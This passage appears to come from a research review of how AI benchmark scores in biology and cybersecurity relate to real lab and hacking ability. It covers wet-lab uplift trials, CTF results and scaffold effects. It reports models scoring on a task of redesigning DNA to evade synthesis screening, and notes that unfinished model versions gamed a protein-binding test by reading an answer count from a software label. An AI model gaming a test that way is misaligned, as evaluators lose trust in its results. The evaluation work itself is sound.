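| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI sets a higher bar than AISI. Only a fifth of the experts score above the 80th percentile. The consensus mark is the score the experts would get by answering each question by majority vote, which is usually higher than most of them would score alone.

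The way refusals are scored can decide whether a model passes. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly and declined or deliberately limited its answers to another 16. It was right on 86% of the remaining 44. The model therefore failed the test as released, but it probably has the ability to pass. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate, whereas SecureBio excludes them.

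Refusals can't explain GPT-6 Astra's shortfall on ProtocolQA, because it scores below the expert mark even if every refusal counts as correct. FutureHouse, a research organisation, first published the questions as a multiple-choice set. In each one, the model gets a common published protocol with a glaring error added, along with a description of the failed result, and has to say how to fix it. OpenAI removed the answer options, so the model has to write its own answer. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of lab experience set the expert mark.

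GPT-6 Astra beat the expert mark on TroubleshootingBench by 12 points and did better on it than on ProtocolQA, although TroubleshootingBench should be the harder test. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that aren't available online, then wrote three questions about each, with subtle errors such as a poor mixing technique. OpenAI had already suggested in its card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the test might be close to saturation, so a model probably passed the expert mark before September 2026.

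If the models relied mainly on memorised protocols, we would expect the opposite result. Part of the explanation is that working scientists catch a glaring error in a familiar protocol more easily than a subtle one in a stranger's protocol, so the expert mark is 54% on ProtocolQA and 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. That doesn't explain why the model's own score is lower on ProtocolQA. The cause could be an answer key that accepts only one remedy where several would work, or faulty questions.

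Outsiders have little chance of finding out why the score is low. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports with a list of what a good report should disclose. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA. Until the reason is clear, it would be unwise to treat ProtocolQA as proof that models still troubleshoot worse than scientists. The ProtocolQA result does show that a lag measured with a single troubleshooting test can't be trusted.

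### Agents that design DNA and program a robot

In all the tests so far except plasmid design, the model's answer is text that someone grades. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks in which they use software to produce something a program can check: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, redesigning fragments to get past the safety checks that DNA companies run on orders, and writing code that makes a lab robot join DNA. Eight models attempted each task ten times.

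The experts were biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, at least a year of lab work with DNA and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and spent 175 hours in total. The table shows their average score and the scores of four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit.

| | Fragment design | Screening evasion | Lab robot |
|---|---|---|---|
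| Experts' average | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on every task, not counting refusals. On two of the tasks, this meant little more than scoring above zero, because most of the experts appear to have scored zero. For fragment design, the averages, standard errors and percentiles fit a pattern in which seven of the 12 experts scored zero, four scored 0.75 and one scored 1. For screening evasion, seven of 13 apparently scored zero.

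Programming probably caused much of the experts' difficulty. Liu and colleagues fixed simple slips such as wrong indentation before grading, but they still found coding errors in several experts' work. They also note that a biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated program instead of writing code. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, SecureBio suggests that screening evasion may be the more informative comparison because it depends less on coding and more on biological creativity.

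Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, beat 11 of the 12 experts on fragment design. On screening evasion, the task that requires the most original thinking, it beat only seven of 13, but within about a year Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all 13.

These results show that models could pass some computer-based biology tasks by May 2025, at most a year after text troubleshooting and at about the same time as AISI's image questions. Models could have succeeded earlier, because Claude Sonnet 4 passed and the comparison included no older models.

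This is compatible with AISI's finding that models in 2025 couldn't complete a plasmid, because the tasks differ in length. Fragment design begins with a target sequence, and an agent gets credit for each requirement it meets. AISI's agents had to find the pieces, put them in order and produce the whole plasmid. A model can do each step fairly well and still fail the whole task most of the time. If it had a 90% chance of getting each of eight steps right, it would finish without a mistake only 43% of the time.

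Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real lab, in June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini-high received the instructions for a commercial kit, the locations of the ingredients and photographs of the robot. It wrote code for a person to run, and the person passed back the error message whenever the code failed to load. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts joined the DNA correctly. This worked better than the simulated version of the task, where the model didn't always check its code before submitting it.

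The experiment shows that the robot scores can carry over to a physical result. But it consisted of three runs of one standard procedure, with a person preparing the equipment and a robot handling the liquids, so it left out most of what makes lab work difficult.

### Reproducing tools and designing something new

SecureBio has since moved to longer tasks. ABLE has nine, which follow a protein-design project from the initial plan to choosing the best candidates and require agents to use specialised biological AI tools. GPT-5.5 showed a strong grasp of the biology and the tools but refused so often that its scores are a poor measure of its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well as any earlier model on every task it attempted, although it refused the broadest planning steps.

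In ReproBAIT, an agent receives a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool. The score is the share of the original tool's performance that the copy achieves. On the same six tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% and a version of GPT-6 Astra without trained refusals reached 83%. In November 2026, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across tasks, so at least one of its copies outperformed the original.

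Scores on agent tasks did not always rise with scores on written troubleshooting. SecureBio tested three successive OpenAI models, in versions without their usual refusals, on a harder form of the screening task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra 72.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra 69.8%. Over the same five months, written troubleshooting scores on the VCT rose by about seven points. SecureBio's experts also doubted that GPT-6 Astra's best solution would be efficient or reliable in practice.

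Liu and colleagues attribute the uneven results on ABC-Bench to how well each task is documented. Joining DNA and programming the robot both have public instructions, but screening evasion has no published protocol. This explanation fits the ABC-Bench results better than the troubleshooting results, where GPT-6 Astra did worse on published protocols than on unpublished ones. Documentation may matter more when an agent has to carry out a procedure than when it only has to diagnose a fault.

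OpenAI's tests of biological design and prediction suggest that models perform much worse when no procedure exists. In one test, the model receives measurements for about half of 411 small changes to a well-studied human protein and predicts the effects of the rest. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 out of a perfect 1, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60. It also missed the thresholds on three similar tests. In an older test, it had to design DNA sequences that bind more strongly than those from a simple, freely available program, and it succeeded only 11% of the time.

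The thresholds come partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI calls them preliminary, so they can't serve as human baselines. The tests can also have flaws that are hard to foresee. OpenAI retired one on protein binding after it found that some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test's software. On that test, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%.

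## Do high biology scores carry over to work at the lab bench?

Nearly all the biology results so far come from models working alone, on text or in software. Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a randomised uplift study at the lab bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its kind.

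The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The trial began with a pipetting warm-up, followed by three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling two plasmids (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. Together, the core tasks resemble the route from a genetic sequence to a virus. A fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA. Participants got a goal for each task, a fully equipped lab and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant. They got no protocols, and their only teaching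 was safety training and a four-hour course on using language models.

Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples from both groups, so the scientists who assessed them didn't know who had used a model. Active Site had also registered its main measure of success before the trial began, so it couldn't choose a more flattering one later.

The trial tested the models under favorable conditions. Active Site chose them for their high scores on written tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which one of them, o3, had outscored most virologists. Active Site also ran the models without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests.

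### Few beginners finished in either group

The table sets the success rates beside the ones that Active Site had assumed when it planned the trial. The actual rates come from Hong and colleagues and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
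| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people using only the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with four people using AI models. The group with models did slightly better at pipetting (82% against 78%) and RNA measurement (10% against 7%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

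Cell culture came closest to statistical significance, with a *p*-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A test that also allowed for harm would have given a value about twice as large. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. In the full groups, people with models also succeeded about six days earlier. The models probably helped with cell culture, but this was one of several secondary comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for making more than one.

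The low success rates matter most for the main result. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Active Site had planned for 90% power to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, but hardly anyone finished. Suppose that models multiply the odds of success by *r*. If a share *p*₀ succeeds without them, the share that succeeds with them is

$$p_1 = \frac{r\,p_0}{1 - p_0 + r\,p_0}$$

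With *p*₀ at 6.6%, doubling the odds would raise success to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting the doubling and a 73% chance of detecting the tripling. So if models had nearly doubled the number of people who finished, a trial like this would have missed the effect about two times in three.

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have substantially lowered or raised the success rate. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate.

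Active Site explains that finishing requires success at every core task, so one or two lucky people can change the result. But some participants were evidently also more able or persistent than others, with or without a model. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have managed both. Instead, four did in one group and five in the other.

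Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI assistance raises success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it is compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit, or some harm.

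People with models also got further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people with models than without them reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because if more people start a task, more will usually reach each of its later steps too.

### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median predictions for completing all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

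| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected models to more than double the success rate, probably partly because of high benchmark scores. The trial suggests that current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, who wrote about it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

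But benchmarks can't explain all of the error, because forecasters also predicted almost twice the actual success rate for people who had no model. Virologists made the largest errors for both groups, yet they expected models to raise success by only a third, so their main mistake was overestimating what beginners could do in eight weeks. After years of doing these procedures, they may have forgotten how hard they are to learn.

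The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After they saw the results, 65 of them answered a second survey. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Forecasters also predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the model group would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. That is a large drop from 27%, given that the new evidence was four successes among 77 people. They may have overcorrected for expecting too much in 2025.

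### Smaller studies in the lab

In an earlier, similar pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025, ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, using either a reasoning model or the internet alone. The results favoured the model, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Wrong answers from the model also delayed some participants. With so few people, the pilot is more useful as a record of what goes wrong than as an estimate of uplift.

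AISI reported a more striking finding in December 2025, that novices had succeeded at hard wet-lab tasks with a model's help. Hong and colleagues place this work, like the Los Alamos pilot, among studies that were very small or short. The work shows that a beginner with a model can do such tasks, but measuring uplift also requires knowing how many would have succeeded without one. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the people with only the internet completed cell culture, so guessing that number can be misleading.

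OpenAI's wet-lab work, also from December 2025, aimed to improve an existing procedure rather than teach beginners. People in the lab carried out its model's suggested changes to a cloning method, and the method became more efficient. Together with the robot experiment that Liu and colleagues ran that June, this shows that a model's advice can work on real materials when the handling is reliable. The beginners in Active Site's trial had neither a robot nor much training, so these results don't conflict with the trial's.

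### Wrong advice about cloning

In Active Site's study, the model group was slightly behind in cloning and more than 13 percentage points ahead in cell culture. Active Site had assumed during planning that models would help most with cloning, by 27 points, and least with cell culture, by five.

Hong and colleagues found that models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning, even though several models had matched or beaten experts on written cloning problems by spring 2025. Cloning seems like the task where a model should be strongest, because much of it consists of reading DNA sequences and choosing parts. Participants with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than those without, but they didn't get the request right any more often.

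In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' conversations with the models and their lab notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Sixty people in the model group had requested materials for cloning, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to make both plasmids, so clumsy lab work seemed to be the main obstacle.

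But many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments, and only some of those were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which fragments people used in their final attempt. Twenty-seven used a wrong combination, and another four had the right fragments but chose the wrong way to join them. Only 29 people followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

This weakens the case that beginners failed because they lacked manual skill. Better advice might not have given everyone a 41% chance, though, because people who worked out the right plan were probably also more capable in the lab. As a generous upper estimate, if all 60 had followed a sound plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have made both plasmids, which is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% for the people with only the internet.

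In AISI's plasmid-design tests, models made similar mistakes with no beginners involved. Part of the delay at the bench was therefore a delay in computer-based design.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a future trial could find more uplift. That's plausible, especially for cloning as simple as Active Site's version, but they are predicting lab results from the quality of written advice, and the 2025 forecasts were wrong because they relied on much the same kind of inference.

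More demanding cloning work remains difficult for models. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether they can combine individual operations into a complete experimental plan. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. On the tasks that require a protocol, it passed 27% of the time and failed to solve 14 of the 50 even with ten attempts at each.

Agents also struggle to decide which experiment to run next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from *LABBench2*, tests this with 20 tasks built from the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics. An agent sees what the lab knew at the time and chooses the next experiment. Graders compare its answer with 20 to 22 criteria based on the lab's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

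The agents interpreted earlier experiments well. Reilly and colleagues gave them one-sentence hints and found that they had the knowledge they needed but rarely used it to choose the right experiment. Each agent tried each task only once, and a choice that differs from the lab's isn't always a bad one. Even so, this is direct evidence that in September 2026 there was a gap between what agents knew and what they decided, and a human beginner's inexperience can't explain it.

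### Could beginners use good advice?

A model can give good answers and still fail to help someone who asks the wrong question or can't tell a good answer from a bad one. To measure this without a lab, Scale AI and SecureBio had novices work on ten computer-based tasks, including virology troubleshooting and plasmid design. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. They could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which are from the same generation as the models in Active Site's trial.

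*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That's a reasonable reading, but accuracy started very low, and the commentary *Novice Uplift?* reports that it rose from about 5% to about 17%.

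This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. A beginner who gets 17% of such problems right does much better than one who gets 5%, but would still usually choose the wrong DNA fragments. In lab work, one early mistake can also ruin every later step, while a wrong answer on a test loses only one point.

The novices with models beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline, but they did worse than the same models working alone. The novices therefore didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability, even when the task was only to produce an answer on a screen.

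Active Site's participants also left some of the models' abilities unused. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although by mid-2025 models could match experts at reading lab images in AISI's tests. It isn't clear that more use would have helped. Neither the number of images people uploaded nor the amount of text they exchanged with models predicted success in cell culture. But people may ask for more help when their experiments are going badly, which would hide a benefit, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

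Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

Judging a model's lab advice may be harder than getting it. *BenchBench-Cloning* reports that a failed plan usually reads as complete and well reasoned, and that only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can see the mistake. If a model needs several attempts to produce a sound protocol, an expert might recognize the sound one, but a beginner could easily choose one of the failures.

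One would therefore expect people with some training to gain more from models than complete novices, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests. Active Site found no sign that earlier biology experience changed how much models helped with cell culture, but its trial excluded anyone with more than a little lab experience, so it was poorly suited to detecting such an effect.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

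Biosecurity specialists have long taken some comfort from the idea that lab skill can't be learned by reading. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged this in a 2025 paper for RAND, arguing that much of the knowledge people call tacit can be put into words and that language models can supply it. They also pointed to people who had carried out difficult technical work without formal training. If they are right, safety assessments that treat a lack of tacit knowledge as a barrier underestimate the risk.

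In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a similar case by sorting skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work, take days with supervision or weeks without it. Running a protocol in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. By their estimate, only an expert's deeper judgement and the ability to diagnose undocumented failures take years. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills.

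As evidence, Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year. These figures show that ordinary people can learn lab work when someone teaches them, but they are weaker evidence of how a person would fare alone.

Active Site's trial tests that, and its results support part of the argument. With no teacher and no model, 78% of participants met the standard for pipetting, and 55% kept human cells healthy through three rounds of growth. Cell culture was the core task that beginners found easiest, although Hong and colleagues had thought of it as a skill that people usually learn from a mentor, since it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye.

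Sceptics can point to the results of the later tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus. Of those who did, only about a fifth of the people without models and a quarter of those with them produced enough of it. Both groups could use the whole public internet, including written protocols, yet more than 93% of all participants failed to finish the core tasks. Written instructions were not enough for most people in eight weeks, but a lack of tacit knowledge is only one possible reason. Many participants had little time left after cell culture, and the reanalysis of cloning shows that a planning error can easily be mistaken for poor technique.

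Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text does. If so, the barrier could be fairly weak and AI could still do little to lower it, because free videos already provide most of the possible help. Brent and McKelvey's claim about the barrier is compatible with the trial's failure to find much uplift.

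Automation could make the question less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a system built by scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. A user needs much less practical skill, but people still had to set up the lab, prepare the materials and deal with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells, and Turner notes that they don't establish what a novice could do with such a lab.

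### Two delays in one result

The delay seen in bench trials reflects both what models can do and what people can do with them. GPT-4 had passed the human baseline on WMDP's biology questions by March 2024. Active Site's trial ended 17 months later without showing that models improved beginners' results on the three core tasks combined. For beginners, the lag between high biology scores and better lab work was therefore at least 17 months, and the trial sets no upper limit.

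The models contributed to that lag by giving bad cloning advice, and people contributed by not uploading photographs. For virus production, the trial's success rates don't show which contributed more.

Further trials could separate the two. Repeating the study with 2026 models and equally inexperienced participants would mostly show how the models had changed, although people may also have become better at using them. Giving the 2025 models to trained biologists would show how much depends on the user. A third group, with a human expert on call, would show how much any adviser can help beginners in eight weeks. If even that group mostly failed, low success with a model would be weak evidence about the model itself.

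The dates will remain rough. According to METR, setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. Participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major set of biology questions. Righetti would like to see such trials about every six months. That schedule could date a change to within about half a year, which is as long as the lag between AISI's biology questions and its text troubleshooting.

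## Did capture-the-flag results trail security knowledge?

Evaluators can run a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) as soon as they have access to a model, without recruiting participants or maintaining cell cultures. They have therefore tested far more models on CTFs than in wet-lab studies, so CTF results show more precisely when models improved.

AISI has been running capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) since 2023 and sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down a 70-task version of the set by these levels.

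| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, the best models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time. AISI puts the figure at just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of AISI's attempts. Success therefore rose faster on expert tasks than on apprentice tasks, where the rise from 9% to 50% took well over a year.

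The two rises aren't strictly comparable. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones, so the expert score partly reflects the higher limit. The 70-task version also has so few expert tasks that solving one more would raise the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

The best evidence for the easiest level comes from December 2024, when the UK and US AISIs tested OpenAI's o1 before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). o1 solved 79% of the technical non-expert tasks, the easiest level, and 46% of the apprentice tasks at least once in ten tries. An older model in the comparison, released by October 2024, solved 90% of the easiest tasks. So before the end of 2024, a model with several tries could solve nearly all the challenges that require little security experience.

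By May 2026, the best models were nearing the maximum score on AISI's set. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest challenges on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that each would take a human expert at least eight hours. Without the token limit, AISI found that success rates were too high to measure how capable the models were.

All these dates are for the strongest models, which their developers keep on their own servers. Models that anyone can download reach the same scores later. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as the best models from four months earlier. In 2025 the delay was six to ten months.

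### Forty puzzles from hacking competitions

AISI keeps many of its challenges private, so outsiders mostly rely on *Cybench*. *Cybench* has 40 challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, covering six areas, including cryptography and web security. The agent gets a task description, some files and, for some tasks, a server to work on.

The fastest human teams took from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes on these challenges. Competition organisers usually assign points before anyone has tried a challenge, so solving times are a more objective measure of difficulty. The times are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If a model solved every task up to *T* minutes and none beyond that, its score would be roughly

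$$\text{score} \approx \frac{\ln(T/2)}{\ln 747}$$

where 747 is the ratio of the longest time to the shortest. Each extra ten points then corresponds to nearly twice the human time. Solving everything up to 11 minutes would give about 26%, and a score of 82% would correspond to about seven and a half hours. Real models are less tidy, since they fail some short tasks and solve some long ones.

In 2024, agents built on eight models each attempted all 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks (17.5%).

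*Cybench* also splits each challenge into subtasks, which are questions about its individual steps. For a harmless puzzle about a locked recipe, the questions might be which file contains the password, how the file is encrypted, and what the secret ingredient is. OpenAI's o1-preview got 46.8% of the subtasks right but completed only 10% of the challenges when it wasn't given the subtasks. Models in 2024 could evidently work out many parts of challenges they couldn't finish. Some of that gap arises because an early subtask can be as simple as finding the right file.

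The later scores in the table are all single-attempt success rates. They come from US AISI and UK AISI, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, TakeOverBench (a website that copies scores from the official leaderboard), a *Cybench* results page that reproduces an Anthropic chart, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | *Cybench* score |
|---|---|---|
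| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% |
| Best model on Irregular's chart | November 2025 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% of 35 tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% of 35 tasks |

Irregular describes scores as fairly flat through late 2024, mostly below 25%, and then rising in the second half of 2025. The o1 result makes the early scores look less flat. US AISI ran that test after fixing bugs in some of the challenges. It also gave agents more tools and let them send 100 messages, whereas the original experiment stopped them after 15 steps. Part of the later jump on the public leaderboard may therefore reflect ability that models already had but that did not show up in the early tests.

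Grading errors can also make models appear to reach a score later than they did. Anthropic found that it had marked some successful attempts as failures. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 89%. Irregular's 82% for that month may be the same model's score before the correction.

Memorised answers would have the opposite effect, and the solutions to these challenges are public. Memorisation probably didn't matter much in 2024, when nearly all the successes were on challenges released after the model's training data ended. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data was more recent. Memorisation could matter a lot for models from 2026.

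Irregular's private challenges are a useful check on *Cybench* because models are much less likely to have been trained on them. Scores on the hard ones were near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. This rise matches AISI's expert results closely enough to suggest that most of the improvement on *Cybench* was real. However, Irregular averaged several models and changed its scaffolds during this period, so the rise reflects better scaffolds as well as better models.

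Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 challenges Anthropic ran on all ten tries. Anthropic no longer considers *Cybench* informative about its strongest models and is deciding whether to keep reporting CTF results. AISI has built harder cyber ranges, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

### Easier sets and repeated tries

InterCode-CTF has relatively easy challenges, drawn from a competition for high-school students. The people who compiled them took an average of 3.5 minutes to solve each one. That is well below the 11 minutes that winning teams needed for the hardest *Cybench* tasks models could solve in 2024, although compilers' and winning teams' times aren't quite comparable.

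The difficulty of OpenAI's CTF set is harder to judge. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the set is a selection from a New York University collection, and OpenAI mostly reports only the "professional" tier. *Cybench* compares a top-rated challenge in that collection to one of its own that took the fastest team 45 minutes, so the "professional" challenges may be easier than the upper half of *Cybench*.

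The scoring is also generous. OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 tries succeeds. If *c* of the 16 runs succeed, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@12} = 1 - \frac{\binom{16-c}{12}}{\binom{16}{12}}$$

A model that solves a challenge once in 16 attempts scores 75% on it, and one that solves it twice scores 95%. Under single-attempt scoring, those results would be 6% and 12.5%. The more generous scoring is reasonable for a developer worried about attackers, who can try again, but it can show success several models earlier than single-attempt scoring would. OpenAI also rebuilt the test between o3 and GPT-5, so a jump between those two models could come from the new setup.

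Extra tries help less when a model reliably solves some challenges and never solves others. On *Cybench*, o1 solved 35% of challenges with one try and 45% with ten. If it had a 35% chance of solving each challenge on every try, it would have solved nearly 99% of them within ten.

### Knowledge and contests in one framework

In October 2025, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues combined security questions, CTFs and attack-and-defence exercises in CAIBench. In an attack-and-defence exercise, each team protects its own flawed services while attacking its opponents'. Models scored about 70% on the questions, 20–40% in these exercises and 22% on challenges involving robots.

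A snapshot like this can show which score passed a given mark first, but only for some marks. If scores don't fall over time, models had passed 50% on the questions by October 2025 and passed 50% in the contests only later. The same holds for any mark between 40% and 70%. The snapshot can't show the order for lower marks, which models had already passed on both, or for higher ones, which they had passed on neither.

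The length of the lag is hard to estimate from the size of the gap, because scores rise at different rates. The best *Cybench* score rose 27 points between September and November 2025, while the best published score on WMDP's cyber part took 17 months to rise 24 points. A 30-point gap could therefore mean a lag of a couple of months or a couple of years.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues call the knowledge scores saturated, which seems premature. A score of 70% is close to the highest achievable only if nearly a third of the questions are flawed, and Grok's score on WMDP's cyber questions rose from 79% to 91% over the following months.

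Their conclusion that knowledge is ahead of ability also depends on the tasks used. CAIBench includes 23 introductory CTFs that strong models had mostly solved by then. Agents did about as well on these as on the knowledge questions, and possibly better. Contests are harder partly because agents must attack and defend at the same time. A contest score may also depend on the opponent, in which case it could stay flat while both sides improve.

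### How a scaffold moves the date

A capture-the-flag score depends on both the model and its scaffold. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model. It rewrote the instructions, improved the command-line tool and changed how the agent handled long tasks. With the same model and token limit (2.5 million), the success rate on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

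How many months that is worth depends on how fast scores are rising:

$$\text{shift in date} \approx \frac{\text{gain from the scaffold}}{\text{monthly rise in scores}}$$

Apprentice-level success rose by about 40 points in the roughly 20 months before October 2025, or two points a month. At that rate, a ten-point gain from scaffolding would bring forward the date of reaching a given score by five months. On *Cybench* in autumn 2025, when scores were rising by more than 13 points a month, the same gain would have brought the date forward by less than a month. These estimates are rough because AISI measured the gain on a different set of tasks, but they suggest that scaffolds distort dates most in the early years, when scores rose slowly.

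A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. *Cybench* tested four scaffolds on two models, with three attempts per task. With a more capable terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, or one extra challenge, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. The extra options may have confused the weaker agent more than they helped it. In CAIBench's attack-and-defence contests, matching the scaffold to the model changed results by a factor of up to 2.6.

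Even a published score for a named model can be very inaccurate. o1-preview solved 10% of the challenges in the original *Cybench* experiment and 20% on Princeton's *Cybench Leaderboard*, which used a different agent.

Developers also need time to build good scaffolds. AISI found that on a software engineering test, a new model with a basic scaffold typically failed to match the best agent built on the previous generation. Knowledge questions need almost no scaffold, so an evaluator who tests each new model once, with simple tools, will tend to overstate how far capture-the-flag results trail knowledge scores.

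### Knowledge dates beside CTF dates

The table compares the CTF results with scores on WMDP's cyber part, which GPT-4 and two versions of Grok supplied.

| CTFs | Result | WMDP cyber score |
|---|---|---|
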